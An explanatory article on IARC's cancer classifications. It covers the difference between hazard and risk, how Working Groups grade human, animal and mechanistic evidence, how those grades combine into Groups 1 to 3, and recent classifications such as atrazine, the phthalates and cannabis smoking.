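# IARC cancer classifications and the confusion of hazard with risk

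## Hazard, risk and the bodies that assess them

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) is the cancer research agency of the World Health Organization (WHO). Since the 1970s it has published the Monographs, a series of reviews in which a Working Group of independent experts judges whether an agent can cause cancer in humans. Agents include chemicals, viruses and radiation, as well as habits and occupations, such as working as a painter. The experts place each agent in one of four groups according to how strong the evidence is that it can cause cancer. Many readers mistake these groups for a ranking of danger.

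IARC classifies both tobacco smoking and eating processed meat in Group 1, carcinogenic to humans. Smoking causes cancer of the lung and many other organs, and processed meat causes cancer of the colon and rectum. In a newsletter article, IARC (2025) explained that the shared label means there is convincing evidence that both cause cancer, but that the risk after long-term exposure is much higher for smoking.

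Risk can differ widely within Group 1 even between closely related agents that cause the same disease. The group includes twelve types of human papillomavirus, the virus behind cervical cancer. According to a note in Certifico's *Agents Classified by the IARC Monographs, Volumes 1–142* (2026), a copy of IARC's own list, the risk of cervical cancer can differ tenfold between these types.

### What the two words mean

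The Preamble, which sets out the rules for the Monographs and was last revised in January 2019, defines a cancer hazard as "an agent that is capable of causing cancer" (IARC, 2019). It defines a cancer risk as "an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur" at some level of exposure to such a hazard. By these definitions, an agent either is or isn't a hazard, though the evidence can be stronger or weaker. Calculating a risk requires specifying the exposure: how much of the agent reaches people, by what route, how often and for how long.

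The previous Preamble defined a hazard as an agent "capable of causing cancer under some circumstances", a definition the biostatistician Lumley quotes in *Bacon vs cigarettes*. IARC dropped the last three words in 2019, but its November 2025 newsletter still describes hazard identification as finding out whether an agent can cause cancer "under at least some circumstances". The change probably makes no difference in substance, since anything capable of causing cancer must do so under some circumstances, but the longer wording is harder to misread.

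Occasionally an agent's name includes the circumstances of exposure. In the list that Certifico reproduces, drinking very hot beverages, above 65 °C, is in Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic"), while drinking maté that is not very hot is in Group 3 ("not classifiable"). Most entries have no such qualifier. For example, the entry for processed meat is just "Processed meat (consumption of)", with no amount.

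IARC has given different reasons over the years for listing a hazard even when the risk seems low. In the older Preamble, as Lumley quotes it, IARC reasoned that new uses or unforeseen exposures could bring much higher risks. In the 2019 version, IARC instead reasons that many people may already have a low exposure, and that for many populations nobody has measured the exposure.

### The four steps of a risk assessment

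Risk assessors generally work in four steps: hazard identification, dose–response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterisation. *Approaches to Hazard Identification* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, equates IARC's evaluations with the first step.

Hazard identification is the process of determining whether an agent can cause cancer at all. The evidence comes from studies of people, experiments on animals, and research on how the agent acts in the body, tissues or cells.

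In a dose–response assessment, the assessors estimate an agent's potency, which is how fast the chance of cancer rises as the dose goes up. For smoking, the dose might be the number of cigarettes smoked per day or over a lifetime. The best data often come from heavily exposed workers or from rats given large doses, while the public gets far less. The assessors then have to choose a curve to extend the results down to doses nobody has studied, and different curves can give quite different answers.

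Exposure assessment examines people's actual contact with the agent. The amount matters, but as WHO's *Pesticide residues in food?* points out, the effect of a chemical can also depend on whether people swallow it, breathe it in or inject it.

Risk characterisation puts the previous two results together into a probability for a particular group of people, along with the uncertainties. Where harm rises in proportion to dose, the arithmetic is simple:

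extra risk = potency × exposure

A potent carcinogen that hardly anyone meets can therefore carry less risk than a weak one that people take in every day.

IARC stops short of the second step. Its Working Groups sometimes rely on studies that also show how risk rises with exposure within the range of the data. Extrapolating that relationship to lower exposures or from animals to humans is outside their remit under the 2019 Preamble, and they do not review other agencies' risk figures. Under the earlier, slightly less restrictive Preamble, IARC allowed that a Monograph might estimate a dose–response relationship within the range of the human data, and that a separate group with the right expertise might follow up with a further publication.

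The Working Groups describe how people come into contact with each agent, but that description has no bearing on the choice of group. In June 2026, for example, a Working Group classified three phthalates, chemicals that manufacturers add to PVC to make it flexible. IARC (2026) reports that they are widely present in air, water, dust and food, and that measurements in people around the world show ubiquitous exposure in the general population. This exposure did not raise their classification. The Working Group put all three in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", because the human evidence was inadequate and the classification was based on animal and mechanistic studies.

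### Relative and absolute risk

Even people who understand the difference between hazard and risk can confuse relative risk with absolute risk. Absolute risk is the chance of harm in a group, and relative risk is the exposed group's chance divided by the unexposed group's.

Take an invented solvent. Among 10,000 people who never handle it, 20 get a certain cancer during their lives. Among 10,000 people who work with it for years, 30 do. The relative risk is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, so a newspaper can truthfully report that the solvent raises the risk of this cancer by 50%. The absolute risk has gone from 0.2% to 0.3%, which is one extra case for every thousand workers. In general:

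absolute increase = baseline risk × (relative risk − 1)

or, in this case, 0.2% × 0.5 = 0.1 percentage points. The baseline does a lot of the work in that formula. Had the cancer been a common one, striking 600 of the 10,000 people who never touch the solvent, the same relative risk of 1.5 would have meant 300 extra cases among the 10,000 workers instead of 10. A relative risk on its own leaves a reader unable to tell these situations apart.

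The number of people exposed matters too. If only a thousand people ever work with the solvent, it causes about one extra cancer among them. If a trace of it gets into drinking water and ten million people receive a tenth of the workers' dose, it causes about a thousand extra cancers, even though each person's extra risk is only 1 in 10,000. IARC has cases like this in mind when it lists hazards whose risk looks low. The second calculation assumes that harm stays proportional to dose, which is the kind of extrapolation that IARC's Working Groups leave to others.

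Estimating how much cancer an agent causes across a population requires all of this information, and a Monographs classification supplies none of the numbers. IARC does contribute to such estimates outside the Monographs. *Four in ten cancer cases could be prevented globally* (WHO and IARC, 2026) linked 37% of all new cancer cases in 2022, around 7.1 million, to 30 preventable causes. So "IARC does not assess risk" is true of the Monographs, which is usually all people mean by it.

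### A series with "risk" in its title

Some of the confusion arose innocently, because IARC's monographs had the word "risk" on their covers for nearly half a century. Soon after the World Health Assembly set up IARC in 1965, the agency began to receive frequent requests for advice on which chemicals cause cancer, including lists of known and suspected carcinogens. An advisory committee recommended in 1970 that experts prepare a compendium. The following year IARC's Governing Council, on which its member states sit, resolved that the agency should produce "monographs on the evaluation of carcinogenic risk of chemicals to man", which became the title of the series.

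The experts soon went on to evaluate mixtures, occupations, medicines, radiation and infections, so IARC dropped "of chemicals" from the title in 1988. In 2019 it changed "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to "identification of carcinogenic hazards". Well before then, the older Preamble, which Lumley quotes, acknowledged that the Monographs evaluated hazards "despite the historical presence of the word 'risks' in the title".

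Even with the new title, the difference between hazard and risk still needs explaining. IARC (2024) published an infographic on it, using smoking as the example. In the 2025 newsletter article, IARC acknowledged that people can easily misunderstand the difference.

### Who assesses the risk

IARC does only the first step, so other bodies have to do the remaining three. Within the WHO system, a procedure sets out who does what. IARC and WHO headquarters have used it in interim form since 2018, after the World Health Assembly asked for better coordination between them. According to IARC's *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026), which went to the Governing Council for endorsement in May 2026, IARC identifies hazards, while WHO headquarters is responsible for the full risk analysis of specific exposure scenarios and for recommendations on managing the risk. The roles are split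 this way because IARC's founding statute covers research but not guidelines or policy, whereas WHO's mandate includes setting norms and standards.

WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) jointly run two bodies that assess substances in food. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) covers additives and contaminants. The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues covers pesticides and sets the intake it considers safe.

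The work of these committees partly overlaps with IARC's. IARC considers every route of exposure, including that of workers in a factory that makes a food additive, whom JECFA would leave out. The two bodies can therefore examine the same substance and publish conclusions that sound contradictory even when they agree on the science. Under the procedure, IARC must agree the timing of such evaluations with the food committees' secretariats, partly to avoid this confusion.

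Outside the UN system, national regulators carry out their own risk assessments, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does for pesticides. Many use the Monographs as an input. IARC makes no recommendations on regulation or legislation, so regulators decide how to act on its findings.

### The four groups and how many agents are in each

The Working Group assigns each agent to a group by combining its grades for the human, animal and mechanistic evidence. The third column below shows the number of agents in each group as of 23 July 2026, according to IARC's online database. The last column adds the one decision made since then.

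| Group | Name | Agents, July 2026 | Agents, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 135 | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | 98 | 99 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | 329 | 329 |
| 3 | Not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans | 498 | 498 |
| Total | | 1,060 | 1,061 |

IARC's July figures already include the three phthalates. They predate the November meeting, where cannabis smoking was the only agent on the programme. IARC announced on 4 December that the experts had placed it in Group 2A. Reuters' *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says* (2026) reports that this was the agency's first formal assessment of cannabis, so the agent did not move from another group and the count for 2A should go up by one. The next meeting, on lead and cadmium, is in October 2027.

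Almost half of all the agents, 498 in total, are in Group 3. The Preamble states that Group 3 is not a finding of safety and often means that the research has large gaps. IARC (2015) still included a fifth category in its explanation of the system, Group 4, for agents that are "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Lumley noted that the experts had used it once in nearly a thousand assessments. The 2019 revision removed Group 4, and its only agent, caprolactam, a raw material for nylon, went into Group 3.

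The totals also do not show what share of all substances cause cancer. IARC picks agents that people encounter and that somebody already has reason to suspect, so one would expect a high proportion of carcinogens on the list.

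## How IARC selects an agent and grades the evidence

An evaluation begins with a nomination, which anyone has been able to make since 2003. Nominators use a separate online form for each agent, and IARC asks them to declare their interests.

The next steps follow IARC's *Preamble* (2019), which IARC updated ten times between 1977 and 2019. For the latest update, it convened an Advisory Group of 21 scientists in Lyon in November 2018. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) explains the group's proposals. IARC began using the new rules in January 2019 (IARC, 2019).

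### Choosing the agents

About every five years since 1984, IARC has convened a separate Advisory Group to sort through the nominations. IARC's *List of Participants* (2024) shows that the latest group met in Lyon on 19–22 March 2024. It had 28 members from 22 countries, according to Utrecht University's *IARC Monographs establish their priorities for carcinogenicity evaluations*. IARC (2024) reported that the group considered more than 200 agents, looking at human exposure to each and the evidence that it causes cancer. The group then recommended which agents should have high, medium or no priority for 2025–2029.

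IARC staff choose the agents for each meeting from those recommendations. They consider whether there are enough relevant studies and the public health priorities at the time. They can also choose an agent that wasn't recommended if a new hazard emerges or an old classification urgently needs review. IARC can re-evaluate an agent when new evidence might change its group, or when new studies link a known carcinogen to cancer in another organ. The Working Group must then consider all the evidence, including what earlier groups reviewed.

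This method favours agents already suspected of causing cancer. Some critics have also accused the Working Groups of leaning towards positive findings. Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *IARC Monographs*, replied that fewer than one in five of the 970 agents evaluated by then were in Group 1 or 2A, and that more than half were in Group 3.

Those proportions have since shifted. By December 2026, Groups 1, 2A and 2B had together grown by 97 agents, while Group 3 had shrunk by six. This doesn't show bias, because the same shift would be expected if priority-setting works and IARC spends its meetings on agents with strong evidence against them. But the proportions were also a weak defence against the charge of bias. Agents mostly land in Group 3 because data are missing, so the size of that group is a poor guide to how a Working Group treats the data it has.

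The 2018 advisers accepted that the selection process favours agents already suspected of causing cancer. They wrote that the programme exists to find things that raise the risk of cancer, and that reviewing new agents nobody has reason to suspect is outside its remit.

### Who may draft, discuss and decide

About a year before a meeting, IARC publishes a preliminary list of agents with a Call for Data and a Call for Experts. For the cannabis meeting of 3–10 November 2026, the Call for Experts closed on 16 December 2025 and the Call for Data closed on 10 October 2026. IARC finds most of its experts itself, by searching the literature for people who have published on the subject.

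People must complete WHO's Declaration of Interests before IARC invites them to a meeting. The form covers investments, jobs, consulting, research funding, paid work as an expert witness and public statements on the subject of the meeting. IARC staff fill it in too. Two months before the meeting, IARC posts everyone's name and declared interests online so that outsiders can report omissions. Participants update their forms on the first day. Observers and outside parties may not lobby them at any stage.

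Five kinds of participant can attend, and only the Working Group decides on the classification:

| Participant | Drafts text | Joins discussion | Evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited Specialist | Only on exposure | Yes | No |
| Representative of a health agency | No | When the chairs allow it | No |
| Observer | No | When the chairs allow it | No |
| IARC Secretariat | When the chairs ask | Yes | Only to explain the Preamble |

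The person who knows most about a chemical may well have worked for its manufacturer, or for people suing the manufacturer. Excluding that person protects the evaluation but loses the knowledge. IARC therefore lets a few such experts attend as Invited Specialists, who can write about exposure and join the discussion but cannot write the text on cancer data or take part in the evaluation. It followed the same practice at the 2018 meeting on the Preamble. One of the two Invited Specialists there, Jack Siemiatycki of the University of Montreal, had declared work as an expert witness for a plaintiff in a US case about talcum powder and ovarian cancer. The arrangement recovers only part of the lost knowledge, because few specialists attend and they cannot draft the sections where their knowledge might matter most.

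The 2019 revision also tightened the rules for the Working Group. Members should now refrain from paid consulting on the agents under review, and from using inside information, until IARC has published the full volume.

Working Group members with no financial conflict may still have to judge their own papers or those of close colleagues, because members have generally published research on the agents or on people's exposure to them. IARC defends this practice by arguing that reviewers need to know the subject and that decades of experience show nearly all of them to be fair. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019), in *The IARC Monographs*, describe the safeguards against what they call "careerism". Someone unconnected with a study must write or review its summary, and someone unconnected with it must also lead the discussion. The text then goes to the whole subgroup and finally to the whole Working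 Group.

These steps should stop a scientist from exaggerating the merits of a favourite paper. They are less effective against an assumption that a whole field shares, which is presumably one reason IARC also looks for a range of scientific views when it invites scientists.

Pearce and colleagues added that members receive no fee, and that few of them will have studied any particular agent because a meeting usually covers several. The second point does not apply to a meeting on a single agent, such as the one on cannabis. Pearce and colleagues also knew of no evidence that members had favoured their own results. These accounts are informed but not independent, because many of these authors had served on Working Groups and the Samet commentary was written by the 2018 advisers and IARC staff.

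### Finding and reading the studies

The Secretariat searches scientific databases for studies of the agent and screens the titles and abstracts. The Working Group checks that screening, adds any missing studies and reads the remaining papers in full. Members write their drafts before the meeting and put their comments on a study's strengths and weaknesses in square brackets, separate from the factual summary.

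In 2019 IARC wrote the principles of systematic review into the Preamble. In such a review, the reviewers set out how they will search for studies and which ones they will include, so it is harder to pick only the papers that suit a conclusion. Each Monograph must now give, or point to, its search terms and its criteria for including studies. Many Working Groups were already doing much of this.

IARC chose not to require checklists or scores for study quality. Most human evidence comes from observational research, where each study has its own weaknesses, and the advisers thought a standard formula would hinder careful judgement. Two competent groups could therefore weigh the same study differently. As a check, each group must publish its reasoning.

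The revision also clarified how IARC treats unpublished research. Regulators often hold unpublished company studies of pesticides and medicines. IARC now invites regulators, and companies through them, to make those studies public before the Call for Data closes. The Working Group can use a study only if enough information is public to judge its quality and results, and to check whether the company has reported selectively. A regulator with access to confidential files may therefore use a different set of studies from IARC.

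### Evidence from studies of people

Most human evidence comes from cohort studies and case–control studies. In a cohort study, researchers follow exposed and unexposed people and count the cancers in each group. In a case–control study, they compare the past exposures of people who have cancer with those of similar people who don't.

Either type of study can find an association between an exposure and cancer when the exposure isn't the cause. The association may be due to chance, especially in a small study, or to bias, meaning a flaw in how the researchers chose participants or measured things. It may also be due to confounding, where something else that goes along with the exposure is the real cause. If coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, for example, coffee will appear to cause lung cancer unless the researchers account for smoking.

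The grades depend on whether the experts can dismiss these explanations:

- Sufficient evidence means that the studies show a positive association and that the experts have ruled out chance, bias and confounding "with reasonable confidence". They regard the agent as an established cause.
- Limited evidence means that a causal interpretation is credible, but the experts could not rule out chance, bias or confounding with that confidence.
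- Inadequate evidence means that the studies are too poor, inconsistent or imprecise to support a conclusion either way, or that there are none.

The Working Group grades the evidence for each type of cancer separately, so one agent can have several grades. In 2025, for example, a Working Group put automotive gasoline in Group 1. It found sufficient evidence that gasoline causes bladder cancer and acute myeloid leukaemia in adults, but only limited evidence for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in children. Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* that the childhood evidence came mainly from case–control studies that asked parents about past exposure. Parents of a sick child may search their memories harder than other parents, which would create an association by itself, and the group could not rule out chance either. Other studies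 avoided the memory problem by measuring how far children lived from service stations. They found more leukaemia within 150 metres, but most of them looked at childhood leukaemia as a whole rather than acute lymphoblastic leukaemia specifically.

In the same year another Working Group reviewed human cytomegalovirus, a common virus, and also found limited evidence that it causes this childhood leukaemia. Researchers had tested blood spots stored from routine newborn screening, so the measurements dated from before the children fell ill. But few newborns carry the virus, which made the results imprecise, and the group could not rule out unmeasured confounding factors.

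The 2019 revision made this kind of scrutiny explicit. Exposure specialists and epidemiologists now review together how each key study measured exposure, and they try to work out which way any errors would push the result. A study may show an effect that isn't there if cases and controls remember their exposure differently, while measurements that are equally poor for everybody tend to hide a real effect.

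Working Groups must now also consider how informative a study is, meaning how likely it was to detect an effect if there was one. A study that follows workers for five years and finds no extra cancers is not very reassuring, because cancers can take more than 20 years to appear.

The fourth grade, evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity, requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of human exposure, agree with each other and are precise enough to make an effect unlikely. Even then, the finding applies only to the cancers and populations in those studies.

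### Evidence from animals

Animal experiments avoid much of the trouble with confounding because researchers decide which animals receive the agent and how much. But the doses are often far higher than people receive, and an agent may affect rats and people differently. IARC notes that most human carcinogens that have been adequately tested in animals cause cancer in at least one species. This doesn't prove that whatever causes cancer in animals also does so in humans, but IARC considers it plausible enough to treat agents that cause cancer in animals as potential hazards to humans unless there is strong evidence to the contrary.

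Evidence is sufficient if the agent increases the incidence of malignant tumours, or of a suitable combination of malignant and benign ones, in two or more animal species or in two or more independent studies of one species. Studies count as independent if researchers did them at different times, in different laboratories or under different protocols. A single well-conducted study can also be enough if both sexes of the species develop more tumours. In exceptional cases, one study in one sex is enough, for instance when the tumours are of a very unusual type or appear at an unusually early age.

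Evidence from animals is limited when it points towards cancer but falls short of sufficient, for example because there is only one experiment or because all the tumours were benign. The 2019 revision added other examples, such as evidence that comes only from observing pets. Evidence is inadequate when the studies are too flawed to show whether the agent causes cancer, or when there are no studies. As with human evidence, a fourth grade covers good studies that find no effect, and in animals these must include both sexes of at least two species.

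When IARC reviewed three phthalates in June 2026, it found sufficient evidence of cancer in experimental animals for butyl benzyl phthalate and diisononyl phthalate, but only limited evidence for dibutyl phthalate. It still placed all three in Group 2B because the mechanistic evidence was strong for each.

### Mechanistic evidence and the key characteristics

Mechanistic studies examine what an agent does inside the body, or to cells in a dish. A single agent can have hundreds or thousands of them. When IARC reviewed its Group 1 agents up to Volume 100 of the Monographs, it found that no widely accepted way to search these studies had existed, and that Working Groups had covered different topics.

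The current approach came out of two IARC meetings in 2012, according to *The key characteristics concept*. The participants looked back over the agents that IARC had established as human carcinogens and identified ten properties that they tend to have. Working Groups were already using these key characteristics when IARC made them part of the Preamble in 2019:

| Key characteristic | In plain terms |
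|---|---|
| Is electrophilic, or becomes so in the body | Reacts readily with electron-rich molecules, including DNA |
| Is genotoxic | Damages DNA |
| Alters DNA repair or causes genomic instability | Leaves cells worse at mending damage, or makes their genomes change faster |
| Induces epigenetic alterations | Changes which genes are active without changing the DNA sequence |
| Induces oxidative stress | Produces more reactive oxygen than cells can neutralise |
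| Induces chronic inflammation | Keeps tissue inflamed over a long period |
| Is immunosuppressive | Weakens the immune system, which can destroy abnormal cells |
| Modulates receptor-mediated effects | Interferes with the receptors through which hormones and other signals act on cells |
| Causes immortalization | Lets cells keep dividing past their normal limit |
| Alters cell proliferation, cell death or nutrient supply | Makes cells multiply, survive when they should die, or gain a better blood supply |

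Some carcinogens show several of these, while others act mainly through one. Ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise equipment, is genotoxic, and the cancer drug etoposide alters DNA repair.

An agent can have a key characteristic and still not cause cancer. IARC warns that some non-carcinogens also induce oxidative stress, so Working Groups should treat that property with caution unless it appears together with others. The same caution seems sensible for the whole list, because it was drawn up by studying known carcinogens, which cannot by itself show how often non-carcinogens have the same properties.

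Mechanistic evidence is strong when results are consistent across several experimental systems and coherent overall, usually with a substantial number of studies in mammals. A very weak carcinogen can have strong mechanistic evidence, because the grade does not measure potency. Evidence is limited when it is suggestive but covers a narrow range of experiments or contains unexplained contradictions. Inadequate evidence means few data, doubtful studies or negative results.

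The Working Group also has to specify what the strong evidence shows. It may show that the agent has key characteristics, and the group then records whether the evidence comes from exposed people, from human cells or tissues, or from other experimental systems. It may show that the agent belongs to a class with members that IARC has already classified as carcinogenic or probably carcinogenic. Or it may show that the agent causes tumours in animals through a mechanism that doesn't operate in humans, which counts against a hazard.

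The revision gave mechanistic evidence a larger role. Working Groups used to classify an agent provisionally from the human and animal studies, then ask whether the mechanistic evidence justified raising or lowering that classification. They now consider all three kinds of evidence together, under rules explained in the next section.

### What the Working Group does with dose–response data

The 2019 limit on extrapolation, described in the previous section, does not ban the use of dose–response data. But in that revision IARC did drop its offer, in the older Preamble, to estimate how risk rises with dose. It also dropped its 2006 offer to compare dose–response information from human studies with that from experiments.

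The experts still use dose–response data to decide whether an agent causes cancer. Higher cancer rates among people with more exposure are a strong sign of causation, and so is a fall in risk after exposure stops. For example, studies of homes with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps in from the ground, find only small increases in risk, which confounding could easily produce. But the increases are about what one would expect from the larger risks among uranium miners, who breathed in much more radon, and this makes a causal explanation more convincing. A risk assessor could go on to use the miners' data to estimate the number of lung cancers from a given level of radon at home, but a Working Group is not allowed to make that extrapolation.

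### Eight days in Lyon

The Working Group meets for about eight days. It first splits into subgroups on exposure, human cancer, animal cancer and mechanisms, which revise the drafts. The last three also propose a grade for their evidence. The whole group then reviews the drafts and proposed grades, and the chair proposes an overall classification.

The working group aims for consensus, which IARC defines as broad but not necessarily unanimous agreement. The chair may poll members when opinion is divided. Pearce and colleagues report that the final vote is often unanimous and that most disputes are about neighbouring categories, such as Groups 2A and 2B. The published volume may include a summary of a minority's reasoning and roughly how much support it had. Outsiders see the minority's case only if the group decides to include it, because IARC does not release drafts, which it thinks would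 mislead readers about what the group finally agreed.

IARC publishes a short summary about two to four weeks after the meeting, normally in *The Lancet Oncology*. It announced the cannabis result 24 days after that meeting ended. The full volume, with the evidence tables and the reasoning behind each grade, takes longer. IARC aims to publish it in about nine months. The volume on automotive gasoline came out in July 2026.

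## How the grades are combined into Groups 1, 2A, 2B and 3

By the last days of its meeting, the Working Group has graded the human, animal and mechanistic evidence on each agent. It then uses a table at the end of the Preamble to turn the three grades into one group. This version follows IARC's table in plainer words:

| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
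| Sufficient | Any | Any | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed humans | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or in experimental systems; or limited; or inadequate | 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong, in any of these | 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with a member in Group 1 or 2A | 2A |
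| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in experimental systems only; or limited; or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, in any of these | 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the mechanism in animals does not operate in humans | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the mechanism in animals does not operate in humans | 3 |
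| Any other combination | | | 3 |

When the human evidence differs from one cancer to another, IARC classifies the agent using the highest grade. That is why automotive gasoline is in Group 1 despite the weaker evidence on childhood leukaemia.

The mechanistic column is the most complex because it distinguishes evidence by what the researchers studied. Evidence in exposed humans comes from people who had contact with the agent. Evidence in human cells or tissues comes mainly from samples that researchers took from people and tested in the laboratory. Evidence in experimental systems comes mostly from live animals and other cells, though it may include a few studies of fresh human cells.

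### The table as a series of questions

A Working Group could reach the same results by asking six questions in order:

1. Is the human evidence sufficient for any cancer? If so, the agent goes in Group 1, whatever the other grades.
2. Is the animal evidence sufficient, and is there also strong evidence from exposed people that the agent has key characteristics of carcinogens? If so, the agent may go in Group 1.
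3. Is there strong mechanistic evidence that the agent belongs to a class with a member already in Group 1 or 2A? If so, it goes in 2A.
4. Is there strong evidence that some of the animal tumours arise through a mechanism that does not operate in humans? If so, the experts set those tumours aside and ask whether the rest still amount to sufficient evidence.
5. How many of these three findings remain: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, and strong evidence of key characteristics? Two or more put the agent in 2A, as long as at least one of them involves people or human cells or tissues.
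6. Is there at least one such finding, but not enough for 2A? If so, the agent goes in 2B. If there are none, it goes in Group 3.

Sufficient human evidence automatically puts an agent in Group 1. The alternative in question 2 leaves the experts some discretion, because IARC wrote only that Group 1 "may apply". This alternative is faster, because cancers can take more than 20 years to appear, whereas researchers can look for DNA damage in the blood of exposed workers much sooner. For example, evidence that ethylene oxide damages DNA strongly influenced its classification in 1994.

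IARC says it has added 24 agents to Group 1 since it re-evaluated the whole group in 2008–2009. For most of them, the key evidence came from studies of cancer or mechanistic changes in people exposed at work or through the environment.

The condition about human material in question 5 matters only when the human evidence is inadequate, because limited human evidence already meets it. In that case, an agent that causes cancer in animals but has strong mechanistic evidence only from experimental systems stays in 2B, even though it has two of the three findings.

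The class route in question 3 requires no evidence that the agent itself causes cancer in people or animals. The experts can rely on similar chemical structure or on similar biological activity, which chemicals with different structures can share, for instance by binding to the same receptor.

Question 4 covers animal tumours that may have little relevance to humans. IARC refers Working Groups to published criteria for certain tumours of the thyroid, kidney and bladder in laboratory animals. The experts discount tumours one site at a time. If a chemical causes kidney tumours in rats through a mechanism that humans lack, but also causes liver tumours, the liver tumours alone must amount to sufficient evidence. IARC says the discount typically doesn't apply when there is strong evidence that the agent has key characteristics of carcinogens.

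A change in one grade can move an agent from Group 2B straight to Group 1. Suppose an agent has inadequate human evidence, limited animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people. It goes in 2B. If one more good experiment makes the animal evidence sufficient, the Working Group can put the agent in Group 1.

IARC acknowledges that its framework may not cover everything relevant to a particular agent, so the Working Group may "exceptionally" choose a different group from the one the framework gives if it explains why.

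### Ten recent classifications

Working Groups classified ten agents at four meetings between October 2025 and November 2026:

| Agent | Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrazine | Limited | Sufficient | Strong, experimental systems | 2A |
| Alachlor | Limited | Sufficient | Strong, experimental systems | 2A |
| Cannabis smoking | Limited | Not needed for 2A | Strong | 2A |
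| Tris(chloropropyl) phosphate | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, human cells | 2A |
| Vinclozolin | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, experimental systems | 2B |
| Butyraldehyde | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, experimental systems | 2B |
| Butyl benzyl phthalate and diisononyl phthalate | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong | 2B |
| Dibutyl phthalate | Inadequate | Limited | Strong | 2B |
| Cumyl hydroperoxide | Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, human cells and experimental systems | 2B |

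For the three chemicals from March 2026 (tris(chloropropyl) phosphate, butyraldehyde and cumyl hydroperoxide), IARC's summary gives only the grades that led to each classification. Readers can work out the other grades from the rules. Cumyl hydroperoxide, for instance, would be in 2A if it had either limited human evidence or sufficient animal evidence.

Farmers use the weedkiller atrazine mainly on maize, sorghum and sugar cane. The human evidence concerns one subtype of non-Hodgkin lymphoma (a cancer of the lymphatic system) in which parts of two chromosomes have swapped places. *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin* (Cattley, De Roos and colleagues, 2025) describes two case–control studies of people exposed to atrazine or the group of weedkillers it belongs to. In the two studies combined, these people had about twice the odds of this subtype (odds ratio 2.03, 95% confidence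 interval 1.12 to 3.68), but no increase in lymphomas without the swap.

The Working Group was reasonably confident that bias and confounding did not explain the result. It could not rule out chance, even though the confidence interval excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect. The interval is wide, the result rests on two studies, and the experts were looking at many types of cancer, so a result like this could easily turn up by chance for one of them.

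Atrazine caused mammary cancer in one strain of rat and uterine cancer in another. Experiments also showed that it causes oxidative stress and inflammation, weakens the immune system and interferes with oestrogen. Some of the hormone experiments used human breast cancer cell lines, which grow indefinitely in the laboratory, but the working group still described the mechanistic evidence as coming from experimental systems.

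The summary *IARC Monographs evaluation of the carcinogenicity of Atrazine, Alachlor and Vinclozolin* (2025) gives two combinations of evidence that each put atrazine in 2A: limited human evidence with sufficient animal evidence, and limited human evidence with strong mechanistic evidence. A later Working Group could therefore downgrade either the animal or the mechanistic evidence and atrazine would stay in 2A. But both combinations depend on the human evidence, and if that were downgraded to inadequate, atrazine would have the same grades as vinclozolin, a fungicide reviewed at the same meeting, and would drop to 2B.

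Alachlor, another weedkiller, reached 2A through the same two combinations, though its human evidence came from a single large study of people who apply pesticides. Their rate of cancer of the larynx rose with exposure to alachlor, even after the researchers adjusted for smoking, alcohol and other pesticides. Again, the experts could not rule out chance, because no other study had found this and pesticides are not commonly associated with this cancer.

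IARC evaluated the flame retardant tris(chloropropyl) phosphate and butyraldehyde, another industrial chemical, at the same meeting in March 2026. Both had sufficient evidence of cancer in animals and strong mechanistic evidence. IARC put the flame retardant in Group 2A because its mechanistic evidence came from human primary cells (cells taken directly from people), and put butyraldehyde in Group 2B because its mechanistic evidence came from experimental systems.

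It makes sense to treat the two chemicals differently because the main doubt about an animal result is whether it carries over to people, and tests on human cells bear on that doubt more directly than tests on rat cells do. They don't remove it, since cells in a dish may not process a chemical as a whole body would. A reader who sees only the words "probably" and "possibly" could easily overestimate the difference in evidence between the two chemicals.

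The same Working Group put cumyl hydroperoxide, an industrial chemical, in Group 2B on mechanistic evidence alone. In June another Working Group did the same with dibutyl phthalate, although there was also limited evidence that it causes cancer in animals. Limited animal evidence doesn't count towards 2B, so dibutyl phthalate would have gone in Group 3 if the mechanistic evidence had been weaker.

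The human evidence on cannabis smoking was limited and mainly concerned testicular germ cell tumours, according to Outlook India's *Can Smoking Marijuana Cause Cancer?* (2026). There was also strong mechanistic evidence that the smoke has characteristics of carcinogens. Together, these findings are enough for Group 2A, even without sufficient evidence from animals. The human evidence alone would have put cannabis smoking in Group 2B.

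The classification covers smoked cannabis. Cazeneuve (2026), in *Fumar cannabis es “probablemente cancerígeno”, según una nueva revisión de la OMS*, reports that the experts evaluated minimally processed plant material that people burn and inhale, such as flowers, leaves and resin, regardless of its strength, its legality or whether people smoked it for medical reasons. They did not evaluate oils, extracts or vapes that heat cannabis without burning it. Reuters reports that the full review should follow in 12 to 16 months.

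### What the 2019 revision changed at this step

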